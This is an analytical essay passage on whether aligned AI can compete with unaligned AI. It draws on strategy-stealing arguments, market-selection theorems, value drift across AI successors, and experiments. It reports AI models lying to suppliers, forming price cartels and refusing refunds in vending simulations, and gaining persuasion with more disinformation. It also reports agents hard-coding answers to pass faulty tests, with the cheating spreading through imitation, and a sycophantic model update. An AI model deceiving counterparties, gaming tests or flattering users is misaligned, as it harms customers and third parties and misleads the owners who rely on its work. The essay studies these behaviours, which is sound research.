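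The extra instruction adds almost no mass to the probe. A probe that can navigate, mine and manufacture already needs enormous stores of data, and the instruction might enlarge them by a billionth. Data is a small part of the probe's mass, so the slowdown might be one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the second civilisation would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than the delay from an awkwardly placed star or a meteorite strike.

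The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race between probes ends after some billions of light years. In an endless universe, even this difference in speed would be too much, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones.

The argument therefore holds only if the race ends, since otherwise the time for the probes to use their resources never comes. The probes must also have the same goals at the end as at the start, after a very large number of generations. Machines have an advantage over animals here, because they can compare several stored copies of an instruction and correct any errors.

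### Why copying a rival requires alignment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied similar reasoning to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Jessica Taylor had argued that if people control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 percent, people should end up with 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. People could be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should end up with as much influence as the AI.

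The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources can use a matching one and gain about as much. Christiano means flexible influence, which people can use later, once they have worked out what they want in the long run. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In some games, one can prove that the second player has no winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless extra move and then use that strategy.

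Some strategies are easy to copy. For example, an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and put the profits toward different goals. Other strategies are available only to the majority. An agent that prefers to work with those who share its values does better when those values are common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the reverse.

Alignment makes copying possible. If every capable AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips. Other people can copy the plan only once they know how to build an AI that competes on their behalf and lets them keep what it gains. Alignment researchers therefore need to build an AI that keeps up with unaligned competitors and leaves people in control of the proceeds, which is a more modest target than teaching it what a good future looks like. So this argument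 against premise 3, that competition eliminates values that put an AI at a disadvantage, applies only in a world where safety research has already succeeded.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, doubted that an AI could be both safe and competitive. Dai argued that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, such as rejecting a good strategy because it is too subtle for them to understand, while an unaligned rival needs no approval. Christiano replied that users would ask the AI to make money and ensure that they stayed in control of it, rather than choose the strategy themselves, and that the AI would know as much about gaining resources as its rivals did. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier proposals described much narrower requests, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that the argument assumed narrow requests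 to show that the AI was safe and broad ones to show that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow proposals were steps in training, and that the finished AI would learn from an even more capable one. That moves the difficulty to the more capable AI, whose judgments somebody still has to be able to trust.

### Eleven ways copying could fail

Christiano considers the assumption close enough to true to serve as a default, though not strictly true, and he lists the ways it might fail.

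| Failure | Why people can't match the rival | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | They can build capable AI but can't direct it | The most important failure |
| Drift over generations | Their descendants want different things | Mostly acceptable, though genetic engineering could make it worse |
| Misaligned institutions | Companies and bureaucracies pursue aims of their own | A real problem, but institutions are still weaker than people |
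| Human fragility | A rival that doesn't need living people can threaten them with a plague | People could go into storage in an extreme case, which he thinks almost certainly won't arise |
| Manipulation | If an AI serves whatever its owner wants, a rival can change what the owner wants | Isolation would help, but people may not accept it |
| Unequal persuasion | Simple ideologies may spread more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility, because it matters before AI becomes powerful |
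| Bargaining | A small group can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half | Possibly very serious |
| Recklessness | Rivals that don't mind destroying the world can take more risks | Probably minor |
| Coordination | AIs with explicit goals may find it easier to combine forces | Probably manageable, for example through lotteries or voting |
| Simulations | Civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, with unclear effects on strategy | Strange, but not an obvious failure |
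| Other preferences | People also spend on the present, while a rival may save everything | A one-time disadvantage |

A tiny minority might gain a large share by threatening to destroy the world. The majority can't credibly make the same threat, because it wants the world to survive. But Christiano notes that a large coalition can often stop a small group from doing something harmful. Whether it can do so in time depends on how easy it is to destroy the world, which depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

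Readers were more doubtful than Christiano. In an informal poll attached to the essay, 23 people estimated the chance that the assumption is accurate enough to act on. Their median answer was 28 percent, and only four put it above 50 percent.

### What financial markets select for

Economists have proved theorems about a similar question. In the 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman applied evolutionary reasoning to firms, arguing that the firms that survived would behave as if they maximised profit. Later economists asked which kinds of investors end up with the wealth as trading moves it from person to person.

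Blume and Easley (2007) survey the answers, including their own, in *Market Competition and Selection*. In 1992 they studied traders who follow fixed rules for saving and investing. A trader who saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else, and divides investments among possible outcomes according to their true probabilities, eventually owns everything. A perfectly rational but more cautious trader can lose to an irrational one whose habits happen to produce faster growth. This is close to Bostrom's worry, because what traders want affects how they invest, which determines whether they last.

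The later result gives more support to the idea that any values can compete. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) models traders who plan their saving and investment over an unlimited future. It assumes complete markets, in which people can buy a claim that pays out if a given situation occurs, for every possible future situation. Whether a trader survives then depends only on the trader's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, and not on their tastes, including their attitude to risk.

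For a simple case, in which chance works the same way every year, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index:

*s* = log *β* − Σ *pₖ* log(*pₖ*/*qₖ*)

Here *β* is the trader's discount factor, the value today of a unit of satisfaction next year. The true probability of outcome *k* is *pₖ*, and *qₖ* is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are, and is zero if they are exactly right. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption falls towards zero.

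Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Ann knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95. Ben thinks the coin is fair but is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98. Ann's index is the logarithm of 0.95, or about −0.051. Ben's index would be about −0.020 if he were right about the coin, but his mistake lowers it by 0.020, to about −0.040. Ben's index is still higher than Ann's, so he ends up with the wealth. Ann would end up with it if they were equally patient, because she is right about the coin.

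Traders' tastes don't affect their success, because what they trade is claims on future income. Someone who expects many heads in a series of coin flips buys claims that pay out if there are many heads and sells claims that pay out otherwise. The most accurate trader ends up holding the claims that pay out. Similarly, impatient traders sell later income to patient ones. A trader who plans to spend the income on medicine can therefore do as well as one who plans to spend it on paperclips.

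That reading stretches the model a little, since the model has only one consumption good and "tastes" describe how satisfaction rises with the amount consumed. The result carries over to values about how to spend income, but not to scruples about how to earn it, because every trader in the model simply receives an income and nobody can gain by lying or stealing.

The result also assumes that traders live forever, never change their preferences, and always receive some income, and that the economy's total income stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if total income grows too quickly, as it might in an AI boom. Real markets are also far from complete. For example, nobody can buy insurance today against an AI system changing its values in 2060.

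When markets are incomplete, tastes can again affect who survives, and accurate beliefs may not be enough. Blume and Easley describe a case in which optimists drive up the price of an asset. People with accurate beliefs see that it is a poor investment, so they sensibly consume more now and save less. The optimists keep saving and eventually own nearly everything. Selection among firms is no more reliable. If prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximises its expected dividends keeps too little in reserve and will almost surely go bankrupt eventually. These results weaken premise 2, since the firms that last need not be the ones that produce the most.

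Patience also looks more important here than in Christiano's list. He treats spending on the present as a one-time disadvantage, which is right if people set up a fund for the distant future and reinvest everything it earns. But suppose people own 99 percent of all wealth and discount the future by 2 percent a year, while AI systems own the rest and discount it by 0.1 percent. If both have accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility, as in Blume and Easley's main example, the AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 240 years, and their share would keep growing. People could lose ground this way even if they were as moral as the AI systems.

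### Rivals that want only growth

In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) tries to isolate the problem that would remain if everything else went well. He expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough. But people might still supply the values that guide AI's labour, as a parent does when hiring a security guard. Alignment may put an AI at a competitive disadvantage, perhaps because goodness is harder to measure than clicks. He supposes that researchers remove this disadvantage too.

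Two problems remain, and Carlsmith thinks people often confuse them. The first occurs in arms races, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals but neither dares to stop building weapons. Both would benefit from an agreement, and better technology may make agreements easier to keep. The second occurs when a rival has an advantage that good agents can't copy and that the rival doesn't want to give up.

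His main example is an agent with "locust" values, which wants to spread and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy gets an agent's probes to the next one 1 percent sooner. An agent that wants paperclips would rather keep the galaxy, so it would join an agreement not to burn any. The locust would refuse, because it wants to burn galaxies.

The 2012 thought experiment contains a partial answer. A patient civilisation can, like its rivals, burn resources while there are still new galaxies to win, then stop as the last ones fill up. It would not fall behind, and it would keep at least the last galaxies it reached. How much would be left depends on the physics of space travel, in which Carlsmith claims no expertise.

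Some of his other examples could matter much sooner. Good agents may refuse to lie, or may reject a profitable strategy because it causes suffering. They may also stop to think about whether a strategy is right while a less reflective competitor goes ahead. These behaviors put an agent at a disadvantage in gaining resources, so it can't remove the disadvantage by delaying its spending.

Carlsmith admits that he makes the problem harder by choosing the rival himself. Somebody can invent a competitor with an advantage over almost any set of values, but real competition may never produce that competitor. He also thinks, however, that selection could push values towards those of locusts without anyone designing one. Agents want power in order to get other things, and those that start to want it for its own sake may compete slightly better.

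To stop this, people might have to forbid the creation of such agents or limit how fast they grow. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The power to suppress every dangerous competitor could also support a tyranny, or a world where nothing new happens. He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such power. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion but dwells less on the dangers.

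He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and outwit one another. If every mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, such a world would contain a lot of consciousness, and perhaps a changing variety of ways of life. It might also contain a lot of suffering and war.

An audience member asked Carlsmith why he expected competition to erode goodness, when markets reward companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to whoever has money. Unconscious machines could trade with one another very efficiently, one making staples and another paperclips, and satisfy every customer in the economy, even if no conscious being benefited.

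In the comments on the talk, one reader estimated an 80 percent or so chance that defence has the advantage in space. Distances are so great that whoever arrives first could protect a star system with a small fraction of its resources, while an attacker would have to send far more. On that estimate, ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. But the same reader noted that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, so defending them would take more resources. The reader also gave a 40 percent chance that a civilisation could trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. Someone with few resources could then ruin the future for everyone. The 80 percent estimate is a personal judgment that nobody can test soon.

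### Making successors that share their maker's values

An agent that plans to grow now and spend later must keep its values in the meantime. One objection to strategy-stealing is that doing so may be a competitive disadvantage. An AI that cares about particular values has to check that each new design shares them, while a rival that accepts any powerful successor can skip the check and adopt new designs sooner. Countries often lost control of their colonies, yet some colonies became so powerful that they spread the parent country's influence further than they would have by obeying.

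Suppose that 2 percent of a lineage's successors lose its values in each generation if nobody checks them. Light checking reduces growth by 0.5 percent and cuts the loss to 0.5 percent. Thorough checking reduces growth by 2 percent and prevents the loss. For every 100 successors left by a rival that doesn't care what its successors value, the lineage leaves 98 that keep its values with no checking, 99 with light checking and 98 with thorough checking. Light checking works best, so selection favours lineages that tolerate some drift, but even these fall behind the rival by about 1 percent per generation.

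This is consistent with the point about error-correcting codes, because copying a system is much easier than improving it. A developer can duplicate a model exactly for almost nothing. But a more capable successor has different internal workings, and it may interpret a part labelled "goal" differently even if that part is unchanged. In Chassang's simulation the constitutions declined, which suggests how repeated revision might erode values even when the hardware stays the same.

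The danger should therefore be greatest while AI designs are improving quickly. If progress slows and the best successor is an exact copy, agents can keep their values with almost no competitive disadvantage, and lock-in becomes likely. A single power might also lock values in by preventing competition, though its departments and AI systems could still compete with each other. Authoritarian states that work hard to control their citizens' values have not become the most powerful societies, which suggests that rigid control of values puts a society at a disadvantage.

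One proponent of the objection gives at least a 30 percent chance that values and competition will remain linked indefinitely. In that case, no AI could keep up with its rivals through endless redesigns and remain perfectly loyal to human values. But an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would have the same difficulty, since its successors would need to keep that goal. The proponent guesses that such a future would be about a tenth as good as one under human control, which would be a terrible loss but still better than a universe of paperclips.

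Continued competition would not erase every early choice either. Living things still carry genes and habits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite competing ever since. Someone today might hope to shape the distant future in the same way, though Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that anyone can predict such effects well enough to aim for them.

Safety research can change the numbers in the example. If a better test made thorough checking require no more resources than light checking does now, the faithful lineage would lose 0.5 percent per generation instead of 1 percent. Researchers could also use such tests on today's models, because developers already build each model partly from the previous one.

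### Whether competition made people kind

In a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that evolution produced human values through Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until they run short of resources. This contrasts with the arguments above, which treat competition as a threat to good values. He thinks AI safety researchers too often treat human values as arbitrary and mysterious. Competition also gives agents a reason to band together against anyone who tries to take over.

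If he is right, competition among AIs might produce cooperation again. A hundred equally strong agents have good reason to stop any one of them from dominating the rest, and they can do this better if they trust one another. Selection might then favour agents that keep promises and punish bullies.

It is less clear that people would benefit. Human cooperation developed mostly among individuals of roughly similar strength, and people have often treated weaker groups and other species very badly. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about the hope that love and friendship will survive because they are useful. AIs might form a stable and even affectionate society that has no place for humans. Millidge's argument gives some reason to think a competitive future would contain things worth valuing, but much less reason to think AIs would look after people in it.

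### Secure property and an early share

Even a patient agent with faithful successors needs to keep what it earns. Blume and Easley's traders can wait for centuries because nobody can take their income away. In space, the security of property would depend on whether defenders have the advantage. On Earth, it depends on courts, police and governments, and AI systems may come to do much of their work. People who live on returns from capital would then need those systems to respect property rights even when the systems would gain by ignoring them. If the systems are unaligned, people who have saved for generations could lose everything at once.

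Aligned agents also need a large share of influence to begin with, because copying a rival's strategy preserves an agent's share but doesn't increase it. In Christiano's example, people end up with 99 percent because they start with 99 percent. A commenter on the essay found this starting point hard to picture, because the commenter usually worried about developers failing to solve alignment and releasing AI anyway. Unaligned systems would then hold most of the resources from early on. The commenter could imagine people keeping 99 percent if alignment mostly worked and only a few unaligned systems appeared, through accident or malice.

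On this view, the timing of safety research therefore matters a lot. Suppose researchers find a way to make aligned AI fully competitive. If developers adopt it while aligned systems hold 99 percent of resources, those systems should keep about 99 percent. If unaligned systems have already taken 90 percent, the same discovery protects only the remaining 10 percent.

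## Does good behaviour cost output? Evidence from experiments

The four views disagree first about whether being aligned slows a system's growth, and by how much (the alignment cost). Nobody seems to have measured this directly, which would require following otherwise identical AI products, some aligned and some not, through several generations in a real market. Researchers have instead measured how well models sell, how much they earn in a simulated business, whether their work passes tests, and what safety training does to their skills.

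### Selling to people who can't check

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales version, a model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini and each given a different life story, commented on both pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. A second method also trained it on the customers' comments. They repeated this with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o then checked the models' messages about products, candidates and stories not used in training for false or harmful content.

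The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Setting | Model | Gain | Share of messages with harmful content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
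| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The study's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, represents an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts.

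The extra deception is too small to explain the extra sales. Llama's misleading pitches increased by about three in every thousand. Even if lying had raised the win rate of those extra pitches from 50% to 100%, it would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something GPT-4o didn't flag, perhaps livelier writing or exaggeration too mild to count. For example, one trained model praised the "high-quality materials" of a watch case, which El and Zou consider vague but not strictly false. Qwen misled more customers but sold hardly anything extra, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The experiment is good evidence that training for sales can produce some dishonesty, but much weaker evidence that the dishonesty increases sales. A company that removed the false pitches before training would probably keep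 most of the gain.

The harms also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populism rose by nearly a fifth on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 cases. But they only had to say which description would make them more likely to buy. One pitch in the study described a made-up silicone case. In a real market, a customer who received something else could return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. The experiment captures any benefit from lying but almost none of the later losses, so it is a better guide to one-off sales and election campaigns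 than to accounting software that a business renews every year.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, a longer test from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to and trade with one another.

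Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is the source for the balances below and most of the conduct. The reports that Opus 5 invented bids and ignored complaints come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Average balance, running alone | Conduct, alone or in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
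| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented suppliers' bids, ignored complaints, joined or proposed price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels about thirty times |

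Astra, the honest model, earned the most, so a model doesn't need to lie to do well in this simulated business. But its lead over GPT-6 Sol, which does lie, is uncertain, because Astra's average on the leaderboard has a margin of error of about $1,074 either way, nearly as large as the lead itself. Astra also cost $810 a run in computing fees, compared with $104 for Sol. If the profits were real, subtracting these fees would shrink Astra's lead to about $380, so an owner could reasonably choose either model.

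Individual lies did save money. Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competitor matched the $1.00, about a quarter less than Opus 5.5 had really been paying. Opus 4.6 got a 40 percent discount by falsely claiming to buy from one supplier exclusively, according to Claude World, a fan site that summarised an earlier Andon Labs report. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 also wrote that not paying refunds had saved hundreds of dollars. Futurism reports that its cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3. Honest bargaining might have won some of the discounts anyway, so the lies were worth at most the amount saved.

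Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", seems to offer stronger evidence that good behaviour reduces output, but most of the losses it reports had nothing to do with honesty. Andon Labs found none of the lying it had seen in other recent Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels, and it earned much less than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its vending machine mostly empty. It did better when Andon Labs had it reason less, perhaps because long reasoning crowded out its memory of earlier events. Only its bargaining has an obvious link to honesty, since Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid about half as much for its stock.

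Opus 5.5 also gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5, but giving up cartels can't explain the drop, because the balances in the table come from runs without rivals to form a cartel with. The contests between models don't settle whether good behaviour lowers earnings either. GPT-5.5 joined some cartels but refunded every customer who complained, and it earned more than Opus 4.7, which refunded none. In a July contest reported by TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400. All these comparisons are between different models, which vary in skill as well as behaviour.

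It is also hard to rank models by alignment. Dalrymple considered Claude Fable 5 a recovery after Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that it behaved worse. Fable 5 lied to a supplier and planned to make a competitor dependent on it. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs, compared with four for Opus 4.8.

Much of this conduct isn't misalignment in the sense of failing to do what the owner intends. Andon Labs told the models to make as much money as they could, and a model that cheats a supplier is arguably doing so. The benchmark mainly tests restraint towards third parties. A real owner might still object to price-fixing, which is illegal in many countries. The score also leaves out any harm to the company's reputation after the year ends. Models often realise they are in a simulation, which may also change how they behave.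 When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, its reasoning usually mentioned the risk of punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about integrity.

A newer test used real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, mainly because it spent little. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a printer of funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. Seventy-seven hours is very short for a new business, but the contrast with the simulated profits is a reason to be careful about treating those profits as evidence of what real markets reward.

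### Work that passes the test and fails the buyer

Lying to a supplier can make the owner richer, but reward hacking usually harms the owner. Suppose a company orders a program that adds numbers, and a typo in the company's test makes 5 the required answer to 2 plus 2. A correct program will fail the test, but one with an extra line that returns 5 for those two numbers will pass. The company then gets software with a built-in error and never learns that its test is wrong.

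In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one such faulty test. The instructions forbade agents to treat test inputs specially and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared file of their teammates' code, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

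Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway, perhaps partly because the file showed them how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. A teammate's warning worked well if it came before the cheat was accepted, but when it came afterwards, 82 percent of agents still cheated.

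In this setting misconduct spreads by imitation, which can be much faster than selection. Vaid put one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, without anyone replacing the honest agents. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents who continued in the same conversation were more likely to cheat again, but fresh agents who received only written notes were hardly affected. We don't yet know whether cheating becomes permanent when accepted work enters the training data of later models. Vaid cites studies, including MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 paper on "natural emergent misalignment", as evidence that cheating learned during training can spread to unrelated tasks. If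 it does, a buyer who tolerates one kind of cheating may get a system that is less trustworthy in general.

Claude Opus 5.5, which invented prices in the vending business, never cheated in this experiment. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The same model can be scrupulous about its instructions and dishonest with a supplier, so good behaviour is evidently not a single trait with a single effect on output.

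Whether honesty would help an agent sell depends on how the buyer checks its work. Suppose that 5 percent of a company's tasks come with a faulty test, and that honest agents fail exactly those tasks. If the company buys more of whichever agent passes most often, cheating agents pass 100 tasks for every 95 that honest agents pass, so the alignment cost is 5 percent. If the company also runs hidden tests before accepting work, as Vaid recommends, cheating agents lose that advantage. If it also values reports of faulty tests, honesty increases sales.

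The 5 percent is only an illustration. Every problem in Vaid's experiments had a faulty test, so the results can't show how often such a chance to cheat comes up in ordinary work. Vaid also counted cheats without tracking their effect on customers, and we still don't know how much money buyers lose to this kind of broken work.

### What safety training does to skills

Training a model to be safe can also reduce its output. OpenAI found this in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model trained on people's ratings of its answers. The training lowered its scores on some standard language tests, though mixing in ordinary text recovered much of the loss. But the training also made the model more useful. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

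The question arose again with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Teaching a model to reason can undo its earlier safety training, and *Safety Tax* (2025) examined what happens when developers try to restore it. Training on a set of direct refusals reduced the reasoning accuracy of two models by about 15 points each. Training on another set of examples, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less.

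Much of this damage may occur because another model or a person usually writes the training examples, which pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting the examples to resemble what the model itself would write. Compared with ordinary training, average reasoning accuracy improved by 30.2 percent with one set of examples and 21.2 percent with another, and the models remained as safe. The further the examples were from the model's usual output, the more reasoning ability it lost. This suggests that a model can learn to refuse dangerous requests while losing much less skill than the earlier results implied.

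Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" impose, and notes that a slight loss remained even with the better methods it reviewed. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a newer training method, leaves the question open by measuring the change in reasoning as

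Δ = *J*(*θ*) − *J*(*θ*₀)

where *J* is the model's reasoning performance, *θ*₀ stands for its parameters before safety training and *θ* for its parameters afterwards. There is a tax only if Δ is negative.

Even a precise value of Δ would not measure the alignment cost in a market. A 15-point loss on difficult reasoning problems might drive away scientists but go unnoticed by people who want help with letters. Δ also uses as its baseline a model that has had no safety training since it learned to reason, and many companies would hesitate to sell a model that readily helps criminals. If no competitor sells the unsafe version, the loss doesn't put any company at a disadvantage.

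### Ten failures reduced, and a loss in following instructions

Most of those measurements concern refusals. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, privacy violations and reward hacking. In the experiments, AI agents run by Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten such failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, invented a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again, for up to two days.

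The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. The best method against deception closed 82 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures for which they both proposed methods, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

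Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, stayed level or rose with the methods against eight of the ten failures, and scores on school mathematics problems with seven. The method against reward hacking caused the largest fall in mathematics, 10 points. But scores for following instructions fell with all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five, including those against deception and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training).

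Any one of those falls could be due to chance, because each test used only 200 prompts. A fall in all ten tests is harder to explain that way, even though the tests shared the same prompts and some of the same models. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so this result is some evidence against the idea that alignment always helps a product sell.

Reducing deception may not require worse instruction-following. The check rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, and agents got no credit for keeping the loss well below that. A method that gave up 10 points of instruction-following for a little more honesty would therefore rise in the rankings. If agents had received credit for both, they might have found methods that lost much less. Small models may also be less able to learn something new without losing something else.

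Alignment also takes money and researchers' time, but here the results are more encouraging for developers. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, against 72 percent for the released model. The agents in the main experiments cost roughly $4 an hour to run. However, the alignment score covered only the same ten failures, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. The agents also needed monitoring because they cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

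### Which good behaviour pays?

Reliability and following instructions almost certainly increase output, because output is the work the customer ordered. They increase the seller's revenue only if the customer can tell good work from bad. In an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, for example, agents became more accurate in the market with fines for mistakes but not in the one without them.

Honesty in selling and bargaining probably reduces earnings when the other side can't check a claim and won't be back. But the loss looks small next to the effect of differences in skill. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a few lies about the price of soda are unlikely to explain an increase that large. While models improve this quickly, the spread of honesty will depend mostly on how honest the leading developer's models are.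 A small loss from honesty would matter more once competitors had copied one another's skills and honesty was one of the few differences left.

Restraint most clearly puts an owner at a disadvantage when it protects third parties, because the owner would keep the gain from harming them. Refusing refunds saves money, and a cartel raises prices for customers who have nowhere else to go. In Chassang's simulation, farms that sent less beer to humans spread faster. The size of the disadvantage depends on what happens to owners who get caught, which these experiments mostly leave out.

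There are no useful figures for some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers most. Chen and colleagues reduced power seeking in a small model, but nobody knows whether a company would earn more or less from a system that quietly gathers influence over several years, or from one that takes care to pass its values on to its successors.

Even the measurements that exist are too imprecise to answer the question. GPT-6 Astra's average balance on Vending-Bench has a margin of error of about 7 percent, so the benchmark could easily miss a 5 percent reduction caused by alignment, which would be a large disadvantage under market selection. A better experiment would run the same model in the same business many times, changing only whether it may lie. If the published margin describes uncertainty in the average, reducing it to 1 percent would take roughly 240 simulated years for each version,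 at $810 per simulated year.

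## Do buyers notice and reward it? Evidence from AI products in use

Even if honesty puts a system at a slight disadvantage, buyers who can tell which systems are honest can offset it by preferring them. Dalrymple's claim that misaligned products don't sell depends on buyers doing this. But consumers, government officials, company managers and people who run open-weight models on their own computers all choose AI systems, and they differ in what they see and what they want.

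### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update got past the company's checks. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures during training, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

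Users favoured the flattering version. Their ratings helped to produce it, and when OpenAI tried the finished update on a small number of people, they seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

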